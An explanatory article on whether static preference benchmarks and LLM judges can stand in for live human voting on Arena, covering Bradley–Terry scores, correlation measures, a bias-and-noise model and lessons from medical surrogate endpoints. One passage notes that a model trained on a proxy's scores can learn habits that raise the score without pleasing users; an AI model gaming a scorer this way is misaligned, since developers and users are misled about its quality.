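# Can static preference benchmarks stand in for live human preference evaluation of language models?

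## What are static preference benchmarks and live preference evaluations?

Preference evaluation ranks language models by how well people like their answers. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a cover letter or planning a trip. In live preference evaluation, people ask their own questions, read answers from two models and pick the better one. In a static preference benchmark, a developer takes a fixed set of prompts, or a stored set of answers, and has a model estimate which answers people would have chosen. This costs far less, but it is useful only if its results roughly match those of live voters.

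*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts language model benchmarks by where the questions come from and what counts as a good answer. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, has fixed questions and an answer key. Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, has fresh questions and an answer key. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have fixed questions and judge answers by a model's estimate of human preference. The voting site that Chiang and colleagues built has fresh questions and judges answers by the preferences of actual people.

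### From one vote to a leaderboard

That site, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) records its move to a separate address, lmarena.ai. The company that grew out of the project changed the name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

A vote on Chatbot Arena starts with a prompt of the visitor's choice. One real prompt in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) asks for a scene from a novel in which a lamia coils around an adventurer. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows both answers without the models' names. The visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting until one model seems better. Besides choosing a model, they can vote "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote and draws a new pair for the next prompt,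 according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare two named models, but Arena's *FAQ* excludes those votes from the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

They chose comparisons over grades because thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme. The price is that a vote gives no score for either model, only a winner. To get from winners to scores, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one number for its strength and ties the numbers to votes by this formula:

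P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Here A and B are the two models' Arena scores. Models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The stronger model wins 51.4% of the time with a 10-point lead, 64% with a 100-point lead, and about 91% with a 400-point lead. When the gap is small, each extra point adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the stronger model's win rate.

Fitting the scores means finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A has beaten B in 64 of 100 votes and B has beaten C in 64 of 100. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, so A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of votes between them, even if nobody has compared the two directly. This is how Arena can rank 427 models without gathering votes on all 90,951 possible pairs. The method assumes that preferences don't form a cycle, because a single score per model can't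 represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a model can have a "64% win rate" when only 49% of votes favored it, if another 30% were ties. Arena also gives new and leading models extra battles, and the fit compensates by giving less weight to votes on frequently drawn pairs.

The papers write the same model with e in place of 10 and without the 400. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the change of scale as multiplying the parameters by 400 and adding 1000, and calls it cosmetic. But a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one only if the parameters are also divided by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* shows for sports data.

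Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates both players' scores after every game and gives recent games more weight because players' strength changes. LMSYS switched to fitting all the votes at once because it had the full record and most language models stay the same after release. However, a company can replace the model behind an unchanged name. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two dated versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version, although LMSYS could not rule out that the site's users had changed in between.

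Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a public model joins the leaderboard after it receives at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. The leaderboard shows each model's score, rank, and rank spread, which Arena defines as the range of ranks the model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores.

Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the runner-up had 1,520, so the formula gives the leader an expected win rate of 51.0% against the runner-up. Even against the fifteenth-place model, at 1,493 points, the leader would win only about 55 votes in 100.

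Counts for the whole platform are larger because it also ranks image, video, coding and other systems. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos claims over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports only "more than 10 million" evaluations, and neither account explains the difference. Angelopoulos runs the company, which earns its money by selling evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

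### Why developers want a substitute

Live rankings are slow because votes take time to collect. In early 2024, Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across the whole site, and the average model had collected 8,000. Traffic has grown a lot since then, but Arena still estimates that a live ranking takes days, while a ranking from its own reward model takes less than an hour.

Careful human judgment is also slow. To check the quality of their crowdsourced votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students compare answers and fact-check them, which took three to five minutes per comparison. At that pace, one expert would need 8 to 13 hours to make 160 comparisons, which is far too few to tell apart two models that differ by 10 points.

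Fixed benchmarks are more practical for testing many versions of a model before release. Arena accepts unreleased models under codenames and reports the results privately to their makers, but the maker has to put the model in front of the public and wait for votes. A team with dozens of candidate versions from one training run cannot sensibly do that for each, and Arena recommends using automatic scores to narrow a large pool to a shortlist before the full live test. A fixed benchmark also lets a developer test each version on exactly the same prompts, while live voters bring different questions each day. Arena estimates that around 70% of its prompts each month are fresh.

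### Two static designs

The name "static preference benchmark" covers two designs, which test different things.

One kind of static preference benchmark tests language models. The developer has each new model answer a fixed list of prompts, and an automatic scorer evaluates the answers. In MT-Bench, the scorer grades answers in short multi-turn conversations. In AlpacaEval, it compares each answer with one from a reference model, which yields a win rate. Arena-Hard does the same with difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. Each benchmark gives a model a single score, and the developer hopes that ranking models by this score matches how live voters would rank them.

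A static benchmark's results depend heavily on which prompts it includes. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts by topic, took 30 from each of several topics, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge an older GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, which would be a lead of almost 600 points on Arena's scale. It won 53.3% of those on film recommendations, a lead of about 23 points. Samples of 30 are small, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. On a benchmark made of film questions, the two models would have scored nearly the same.

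The scorer is either a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model is a language model converted to put out a number where it used to put out text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score, then train it on pairs in which a person chose one answer and rejected the other. For each pair the training minimizes

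−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where the two r's are the scores of the two answers. If both get the same score, the predicted chance that the person prefers the chosen one is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that the strength now belongs to one answer to one prompt and not to a whole language model.

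An LLM judge needs no such training. The developer gives a general model the question and both answers and asks it which is better. GPT-4 was the usual choice in the early benchmarks.

The other static design tests the scorer, which is a reward model or judge. The developer stores many thousands of examples, each with a prompt, two answers and the known preference between them, and checks how often the scorer favors the preferred answer. RewardBench works this way, and so does PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which draws part of its data from human votes in Chatbot Arena. A high score is evidence that the scorer could stand in for a voter, but not that people will like any particular chatbot, because the benchmark doesn't test new language models. Developers also use the score to predict whether people will like a language model trained to earn high scores from that scorer. This is a much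 stronger claim, which PPE's creators tested with a training experiment.

### Putting a number on the match

For single votes, the measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of human votes that the scorer predicts correctly. Random guessing gets 50%. In the vote-quality check by Chiang and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the crowd on 75.6% of comparisons. People also disagree with each other, so a scorer's accuracy should be judged against human agreement rates rather than 100%. The crowd agreed with individual experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, and two experts agreed with each other on 79% of comparisons in one set and 90% in another.

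For whole rankings the usual measure is a correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). There are three in common use, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Take five invented models:

| Model | Arena score | Live rank | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1500 | 1 | 70 | 2 |
| W | 1490 | 2 | 68 | 3 |
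| X | 1480 | 3 | 72 | 1 |
| Y | 1400 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| Z | 1300 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation depends on how far each model moves between the two rankings. V and W each drop one place and X rises two, so the squared moves add up to 6. With n = 5 models, the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)) gives 0.70.

Kendall's correlation compares the order of each pair of models in the two rankings. Five models make ten pairs. The benchmark ranks eight in the same order as the live evaluation and two (V and X, W and X) in the opposite order, so the correlation is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. It is the easiest of the three measures to interpret because, without ties, a value of 0.60 always means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

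Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two columns of scores, rather than their ranks, fit a straight line. Here it is 0.99. The weak models Y and Z score far below the others in both columns and dominate the calculation, so the disagreement among the top three has little effect on it.

Whether 0.99 or 0.60 is the better measure of this benchmark depends on the decision a developer has to make. A developer who wants to discard weak models can trust the benchmark completely. One who wants the best model will pick X, which live voters ranked third, but this is a small mistake because V would beat X in only 53 out of 100 votes.

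Pairwise accuracy can also be low when rank correlation is high. A scorer that never reads the answers and always votes for the model with the higher Arena score would rank the models perfectly, with all three correlations of ranks and scores at or near 1. Yet it would be right on only 51.4% of votes between V and W, whose Arena scores are 10 points apart.

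## What must be true for a benchmark score to replace human votes?

Developers use static preference benchmarks to make three kinds of prediction. They may want to predict a vote (which of two answers a particular person will choose), a ranking (which models people like better over many prompts), or the effect of a change (whether people will like a model more after its developer retrains it or rewrites its instructions).

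Predicting votes, predicting rankings and predicting the effect of a change are different tasks, and a benchmark can be good at one and bad at another. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that validation usually covers votes and rankings, while a company deciding whether to release an update needs to know the effect of the change.

### Poor guesses about votes can give a good ranking

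PPE, the benchmark that draws partly on stored Chatbot Arena votes, shows how much agreement with individual votes can differ from agreement with the human ranking of models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on the answers of 20 models. They measured the pairwise accuracy of reward models and LLM judges on these votes, excluding ties, then ranked the 20 models by each scorer's picks and compared that ranking with the human one. The last column below converts their Kendall correlations into counts of model pairs.

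| Scorer | Votes predicted correctly | Spearman's correlation with the human ranking | Model pairs in the human order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge (Arena-Hard instructions) | 67.7% | 0.962 | 177 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.932 | 173 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.653 | 144 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.892 | 168 |
| "Longer answer wins" | 59.8% | 0.335 | 123 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 57.2% | 0.541 | 130 |
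| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.955 | 175 |

The reward models Skywork-Gemma-27B and InternLM2-1.8B both predict individual votes only slightly better than chance, and InternLM2 is marginally more accurate. But Skywork's ranking orders 175 of the 190 model pairs as humans do, nearly as many as GPT-4o's, while InternLM2's orders 130 that way. A random ranking would match the human order on about 95.

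One scorer can predict individual votes better than another and still get the ranking wrong. Suppose voters choose model A over model B on 64 of 100 prompts, which is a 100-point lead. An erratic scorer also picks A on 64 prompts, but its picks are unrelated to the voters' choices. It matches the voters on only about 54 prompts (0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54), yet it gives A the correct lead. A lopsided scorer matches the voters on 76 prompts, but all 24 of its mistakes favor B, so it picks A only 40 times and puts A 70 points behind.

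More prompts help only the erratic scorer. On 100 prompts, chance would typically move A's share by about 5 percentage points in either direction. On 10,000 prompts, it would move A's share by only half a point. The lopsided scorer would still give A about 40%, with less random variation around that figure.

Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It predicts more votes correctly than Skywork does, because voters tend to choose longer answers. But some models consistently write longer answers than others, so the baseline's mistakes favor those models on prompt after prompt.

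InternLM2's poor ranking also seems to come from bias rather than chance. Frick and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, and found it was 69.5% for both InternLM2 and Skywork. InternLM2's picks separated the models as clearly as Skywork's did, but often put the wrong one ahead.

More recent judges vary just as much. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges assess 4,000 stored Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. They measured agreement with the human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest kappa, only 0.30, but it put 34 of the 36 model pairs in the same order as humans did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and ordered 21 pairs correctly. Han and Kim had registered a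 prediction that the median judge would reach a Kendall correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking despite disagreeing with many votes, but the median was 0.67. A judge that predicts individual votes poorly can still rank models well, as Gemini did, but developers cannot assume that it will.

Their most useful test measured how many verdicts it took to name the voters' favorite at least 95% of the time, using the 23 model pairs in which voters favored one side by at least 60 to 40. Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. The voters needed 50 or more on eight pairs, because single votes are noisier than Flash-Lite's verdicts. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every size tested, up to 100 verdicts, because its preferences on those pairs favored the wrong model or were too weak to detect.

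The ranking alone would not have shown whether Luna's mistakes were random or biased, because nine models are too few to tell the difference. Han and Kim simulated judges that made random mistakes at the same rate as the real ones, and every real judge's rank correlation fell within the range of the simulated judges' correlations.

On mathematics problems, too, LLM judges are more reliable across many verdicts than on a single one. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) recommends against relying on individual verdicts, but finds that judges consistently pick out the model that solves more problems.

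### A model of bias and noise

These examples suggest a simple way to think about any benchmark. Each model's two scores have the following parts:

proxy score = quality + bias + proxy noise

live score = quality + live noise

Quality is the Arena score that a model would get from unlimited votes. Bias is the proxy's lasting error for that model. For example, if a scorer overrates a model's formatting, the bias might be +30 points. Proxy noise comes from the limited number of prompts, and live noise from the limited number of votes. The live score has no bias term because quality is defined as what live voters prefer, even if they prefer the wrong things.

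Suppose these four quantities vary independently across models, with standard deviations q for quality, b for bias, m for proxy noise and n for live noise. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Quality is the only part that the two scores share, so their covariance is q². Variances of independent parts add up, so the proxy score has a variance of q² + b² + m² and the live score has a variance of q² + n². Therefore

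correlation = q² / √((q² + b² + m²)(q² + n²))

Suppose a benchmark's bias has a standard deviation of 30 Arena points, and the noise in the benchmark score and in the Arena score each has a standard deviation of 10. Across a broad field of models whose quality has a standard deviation of 100, the correlation between the two scores is 10,000 / √(11,000 × 10,100), or 0.95. Among close rivals whose quality has a standard deviation of 15, it is 225 / √(1,225 × 325), or 0.36.

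The benchmark's errors are the same size in both cases, but the real differences between close rivals are much smaller, so the errors obscure them more. Statisticians call this range restriction. The close rivals in this example are realistic, because the top fifteen models on Arena in November 2026 were within 34 points of each other.

| What the developer improves | Correlation, broad field | Correlation, close rivals |
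|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited prompts (m = 0) | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited votes (n = 0) | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| No bias (b = 0) | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| No bias and unlimited prompts | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Adding prompts barely raises the correlation between proxy and live scores among closely matched models, because it reduces only the proxy's noise. Removing the proxy's bias nearly doubles the correlation. Even a perfect proxy reaches a correlation of only 0.83, because the live scores are noisy too.

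A benchmark lead also predicts a smaller real lead among the close rivals than in the broad field. On average, the share of a benchmark lead that reflects real quality is q² / (q² + b² + m²), so a 100-point benchmark lead predicts a real lead of 91 points in the broad field and 18 points among the close rivals. If all the parts follow bell curves, the benchmark picks the worse of two randomly chosen models 10% of the time in the broad field and 36% among the close rivals.

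Readers can therefore learn little from a published correlation unless they know which models went into it. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) repeat an earlier warning that outliers, like the two weak models in the five-model example, can inflate Pearson's correlation arbitrarily. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same problem for LLM judges of search engines. Researchers validate these judges on a wide range of systems, then use them to compare a few strong systems or small variations of a single system.

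*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence of this. The Spearman correlation between ordinary exam-style benchmarks and a ranking of models by helpfulness was 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters and 0.15 among those with at least 70 billion. The evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap and the helpfulness ranking came from a reward model rather than from people. Giving more weight to the exam questions that best predicted helpfulness raised the correlation for the largest models to 0.71, which corresponds to reducing the bias in the formula.

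Wei and Jia offer better evidence that bias matters more than noise. They compared human ratings with automatic metrics on 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems. One metric, BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, disagreed with the human ratings about which system was better 14.1% of the time. By resampling the data, Wei and Jia attributed 12.7 percentage points of this to bias and less than one point each to noise in the ratings and the limited size of the test set. For ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, bias accounted for 29.4 of the 29.6 points of disagreement. Larger test sets would therefore have barely reduced either metric's disagreement with human ratings. The proportions may differ for modern LLM judges, which are much less crude than BLEU and ROUGE.

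Low noise is still an advantage when human judgments are scarce. Wei and Jia describe a translation competition in which human raters disagreed with most metrics about a pair of systems, but a second round of human ratings agreed with the metrics. In the worked example, the proxy's bias and noise together have a standard deviation of √(30² + 10²), or 31.6 points. Live noise would be equally large if Arena collected a tenth as many votes, and with even fewer, the biased benchmark would be the better guide to quality.

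Wei and Jia also found that some translation metrics beat human ratings when the two systems were close in quality. This suggests that bias may be smaller among close systems than in a broad field, whereas the formula assumes it is equally large. Only differences in bias affect a ranking, so overrating every model by 50 points changes nothing. Two versions of the same model often share most of their habits, so their biases may nearly cancel, and the benchmark may compare them much better than a correlation of 0.36 suggests. But if the new version differs mainly in a habit that the scorer overrates, such as writing longer answers, its whole gain on the benchmark may be bias.

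### Lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades working on how to predict the effect of a change. A trial that measures survival can take many years, so researchers often measure an outcome they can observe sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. In AIDS research, for example, they have used the number of CD4 immune cells in the blood as a surrogate for survival.

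The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal criterion for surrogate outcomes in 1989. According to Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, he required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. Once a patient's surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help predict the outcome.

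For language models, the final condition means that once a developer knows how the proxy scored two answers, knowing which models wrote them should not help predict the vote. A proxy that scores longer answers higher fails this condition because it gives two equally long answers the same score, but voters will still tend to choose the one from the stronger model.

Developers can run this check on stored votes because the scorer and the voter judge the same answers. They usually can't run it on a fixed-prompt benchmark, because no voter has seen the answers the scorer judges.

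A surrogate that meets Prentice's conditions may still not be safe to rely on. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the conditions do not account for factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers therefore assess two kinds of surrogacy separately. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate go on to have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

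Breast cancer provides a case where the first holds without the second. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue the surgeon removes contains no invasive cancer, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, with a confidence interval from 0% to 25%. Survival without disease was a much better surrogate in eight trials of a different breast cancer treatment, where the effect on it explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

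Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can work for patients and fail for treatments.

- **Common causes:** Patients with less dangerous tumors may respond better to drugs and also live longer, whichever drug they get. In the same way, a large model with good training data may do well both on a benchmark and with live voters. The benchmark then ranks existing models correctly, but raising a model's benchmark score by some other means may do nothing for users.
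- **Direct effects:** A drug can shrink tumors and also damage the heart. Retraining a model might improve its answers to the short prompts in a benchmark while making it worse in long conversations, which the benchmark doesn't test.
- **Reactions to the surrogate:** Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumors did not respond, which hides the advantage of a drug that produces more responses. This matters less on Arena, because voters don't see benchmark scores. The nearest equivalent is a developer who sees a bad score and fixes the model before release, so that voters judge a different model from the one the benchmark tested.

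The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that generally goes along with good outcomes but harms the patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. People with these heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, so suppressing them seemed bound to help. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes a large trial that then gave heart attack survivors encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists similar failures, including fluoride treatment that increased both bone density and fractures.

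Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that when the two effects are small, the paradox can occur even if they are strongly correlated, because a modest error can make a loss look like a gain. Language model developers often face this risk, since many updates change a model only slightly.

Medical statisticians calculate a surrogate threshold effect for this, which Weir and Taylor describe as the smallest gain on the surrogate that justifies expecting a gain in the true outcome. The bias-and-noise model gives a threshold for language models too. Suppose an old and a new version differ as much as two of the close rivals above, and all the components are normally distributed. To be 95% sure that the new version is better, a developer would need it to lead by 172 points on the benchmark. The expected real lead would then be 18% of that, or about 32 points, with a standard deviation of 19. Benchmark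 gaps this large would occur in only about one comparison in 2,000. In the broad field, a lead of 77 points would be enough, and more than half of all pairs would differ by that much.

### Does the medical theory work for language models?

Schultzberg applies the theory to language model products by treating each product change as a clinical trial. The developer collects past changes, measures each one's effect on the benchmark and on users' behavior, and checks whether the first effect predicts the second. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold perfectly within every change even when the benchmark does not predict which changes help users. The condition can also fail within every change even when the benchmark's effects match the effects on users exactly. So a developer cannot establish trial-level surrogacy by testing votes more carefully.

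Suppose an LLM judge marks answers from the old and new versions of a product as good or bad. Schultzberg shows that if the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its mistakes only shrink the measured gain or loss. If it is more accurate on one version, its mistakes can make a loss look like a gain. The lopsided scorer of models A and B has the same problem.

Noise can also make a benchmark seem less predictive than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a change's true effect on the benchmark explains 60% of the variation in its true effect on users. Real differences between changes make up 80% of the variation in the measured benchmark effects and 50% of the variation in the measured effects on users, and noise accounts for the rest. The measured benchmark effects therefore explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variation in the measured effects on users. A developer who knows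 how noisy the measurements are can correct for this.

One disagreement between a benchmark and a live test is only weak evidence against the benchmark. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials with a valid surrogate. The trials detected a significant effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time, so many of them would have made a valid surrogate look invalid.

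But noise does not explain every weak result. Schultzberg tested the method on 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of website experiments. The relationship between the two effects was weak even though both had been measured precisely, and the resulting decision rule sent every change to a live test. Frick and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a reward model ranked existing models and how much people liked the models trained with it, although they tested only nine reward models.

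Developers have a large advantage over medical researchers because a live test of a language model takes days rather than years, so a company can build a record of dozens of changes fairly quickly. Their disadvantage is that they can train a model directly on the proxy's scores, which gives it many chances to learn habits that raise the score without making people like its responses more.

A good record can also go out of date. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients had gained access to more treatments after their cancer progressed, so the first treatment mattered less to how long they lived. They also warn that a surrogate's record with older drugs may not apply to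 a drug that works in a new way. Likewise, correctly predicting the effect of rewriting a model's instructions gives a benchmark no track record on a new training method.

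## How much of a live ranking is noise?

When a benchmark and Arena rank two models in opposite orders, Arena may be wrong. Its scores come from a limited number of votes by whoever happened to visit, and adjacent models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Before blaming the benchmark for a mismatch, a developer needs to know how much the live scores would differ if other people had voted.

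### How many votes it takes

The simplest case is a head-to-head test without ties. If model A is 10 points stronger than model B, it should win 51.44% of votes. Over n votes, A's share varies by chance with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the interval to just exclude 50%, those 1.96 standard errors must equal A's edge of 1.44 percentage points, so

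n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² = 3.84 × 0.2498 / 0.000207 ≈ 4,600

This number is too optimistic for planning a test because it assumes that A wins exactly 51.44% of the votes collected. A will do worse than that by chance half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. A developer needs about 9,500 votes to have an 80% chance of a clear result (80% power).

| True gap in points | Stronger model's win rate | Votes for a 95% interval that just excludes 50% | Votes for 80% power |
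|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 | 380 |

Halving the gap quadruples the votes. The 7-point row is the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

Most of the evidence behind an Arena score is indirect, because each model's votes are spread over many opponents. If a model has n votes against opponents of about its own strength, and their scores are already known, its score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, where 347 is 400/(0.5 × ln 10). The 95% interval is about ±22 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum for joining the leaderboard, and ±7 at 10,000. Comparing two models this way includes the error in both scores, so separating models 10 points apart takes about 9,300 votes for each, or 18,500 in total, four times as many as in the head-to-head test.

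Votes on uneven matches also provide less information. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the models wins. This is 0.25 when the models are equal and 0.083, a third as much, when one leads by 400 points. LMSYS therefore designed a rule that favors the pairs whose next vote would narrow the confidence intervals most. In simulations based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the models' win rates against each other to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The saving was much smaller for the models' scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

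An analyst who discards ties must collect more votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models and 44% of comparisons between two versions of one model. At those rates, getting 4,600 decisive votes takes about 7,100 votes for unrelated models, or 8,300 for two versions of one model.

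Arena counts a tie as half a win, which changes the meaning of a 10-point gap. The 51.4% is then an average over all votes, including ties. If 35% of votes are ties, the stronger model must win 52.2% of the decisive votes to reach that average. This is a bigger edge, so about 3,000 votes in total are enough for the interval to exclude equality, and 6,200 give 80% power. Researchers also disagree about how to treat "both are bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out, while *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) counts them as ties.

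### Voters who vote more than once

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that votes are independent, but some people vote many times. Twenty votes from a visitor who dislikes long answers provide less information than 20 votes from different people. If everyone votes m times and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 votes each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 20,000 votes are about as informative as 10,000 independent ones. Analysts often can't make this correction. For example, the Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify which votes came from the same person.

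A cruder check compares the variance in results with the variance expected if every vote were an independent coin toss. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times the expected variance in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in a smaller set from 2025. If all the extra variance in the 2024 data were noise, the head-to-head test would need 7,900 votes instead of 4,600. That is probably too pessimistic, because some of the extra variance comes from pairs of models whose results really do depart from the Bradley–Terry formula.

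Some voters don't compare the answers. LMSYS hand-picked 25 users with meaningless or repetitive prompts (such as typing "hi" a hundred times) and mixed them with 25 ordinary users. It then tried to detect the bad voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At the stricter of two settings, this method flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 bad voters. Careless voting has a modest effect on the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

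### When one score per model is not enough

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the formula is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model gives each of the 427 Arena models a score and calculates the win rate for any pair from the difference between their scores. It therefore describes the win rates of all 90,951 pairs with only 426 free parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that many patterns of win rates do not fit any set of scores.

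One such pattern involves related models. In the data of Bakshi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply that it should have won 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the gap between them is 105 points when measured directly and 73 when measured through other models. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

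Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect by multiplying the score gap between two models by a factor k, which they set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for related ones. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A 10-point lead between two versions of one model therefore counts the same as a 13.7-point lead between unrelated models.

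Their explanation comes from older research on how people choose. Two recordings of the same symphony differ in few respects, so if one has better sound, most listeners will pick it. The choice between a symphony and a jazz record depends on taste, so a small advantage in quality sways fewer people. Two versions of a model likewise tend to give similar answers, so a voter either sees no difference and calls a tie or notices the one thing that has improved.

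The size of the effect is uncertain. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19. In the 2025 data it was 1.23, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 2.37. They also set the correction using earlier data and tested it on later votes, but could not establish that it improved predictions of which model would win.

The effect hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. Correcting for it moved models by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But it matters to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were.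 A developer can avoid this error by having people compare the two versions directly.

The other pattern is a cycle of preferences, which can form even when each individual is consistent. Suppose prompts are split equally among code, fiction and mathematics, and voters rank three models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on fiction, and C > A > B on mathematics. A beats B on code and mathematics, B beats C on code and fiction, and C beats A on fiction and mathematics. Each model wins two-thirds of the votes against one rival and loses two-thirds against the other, so the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score.

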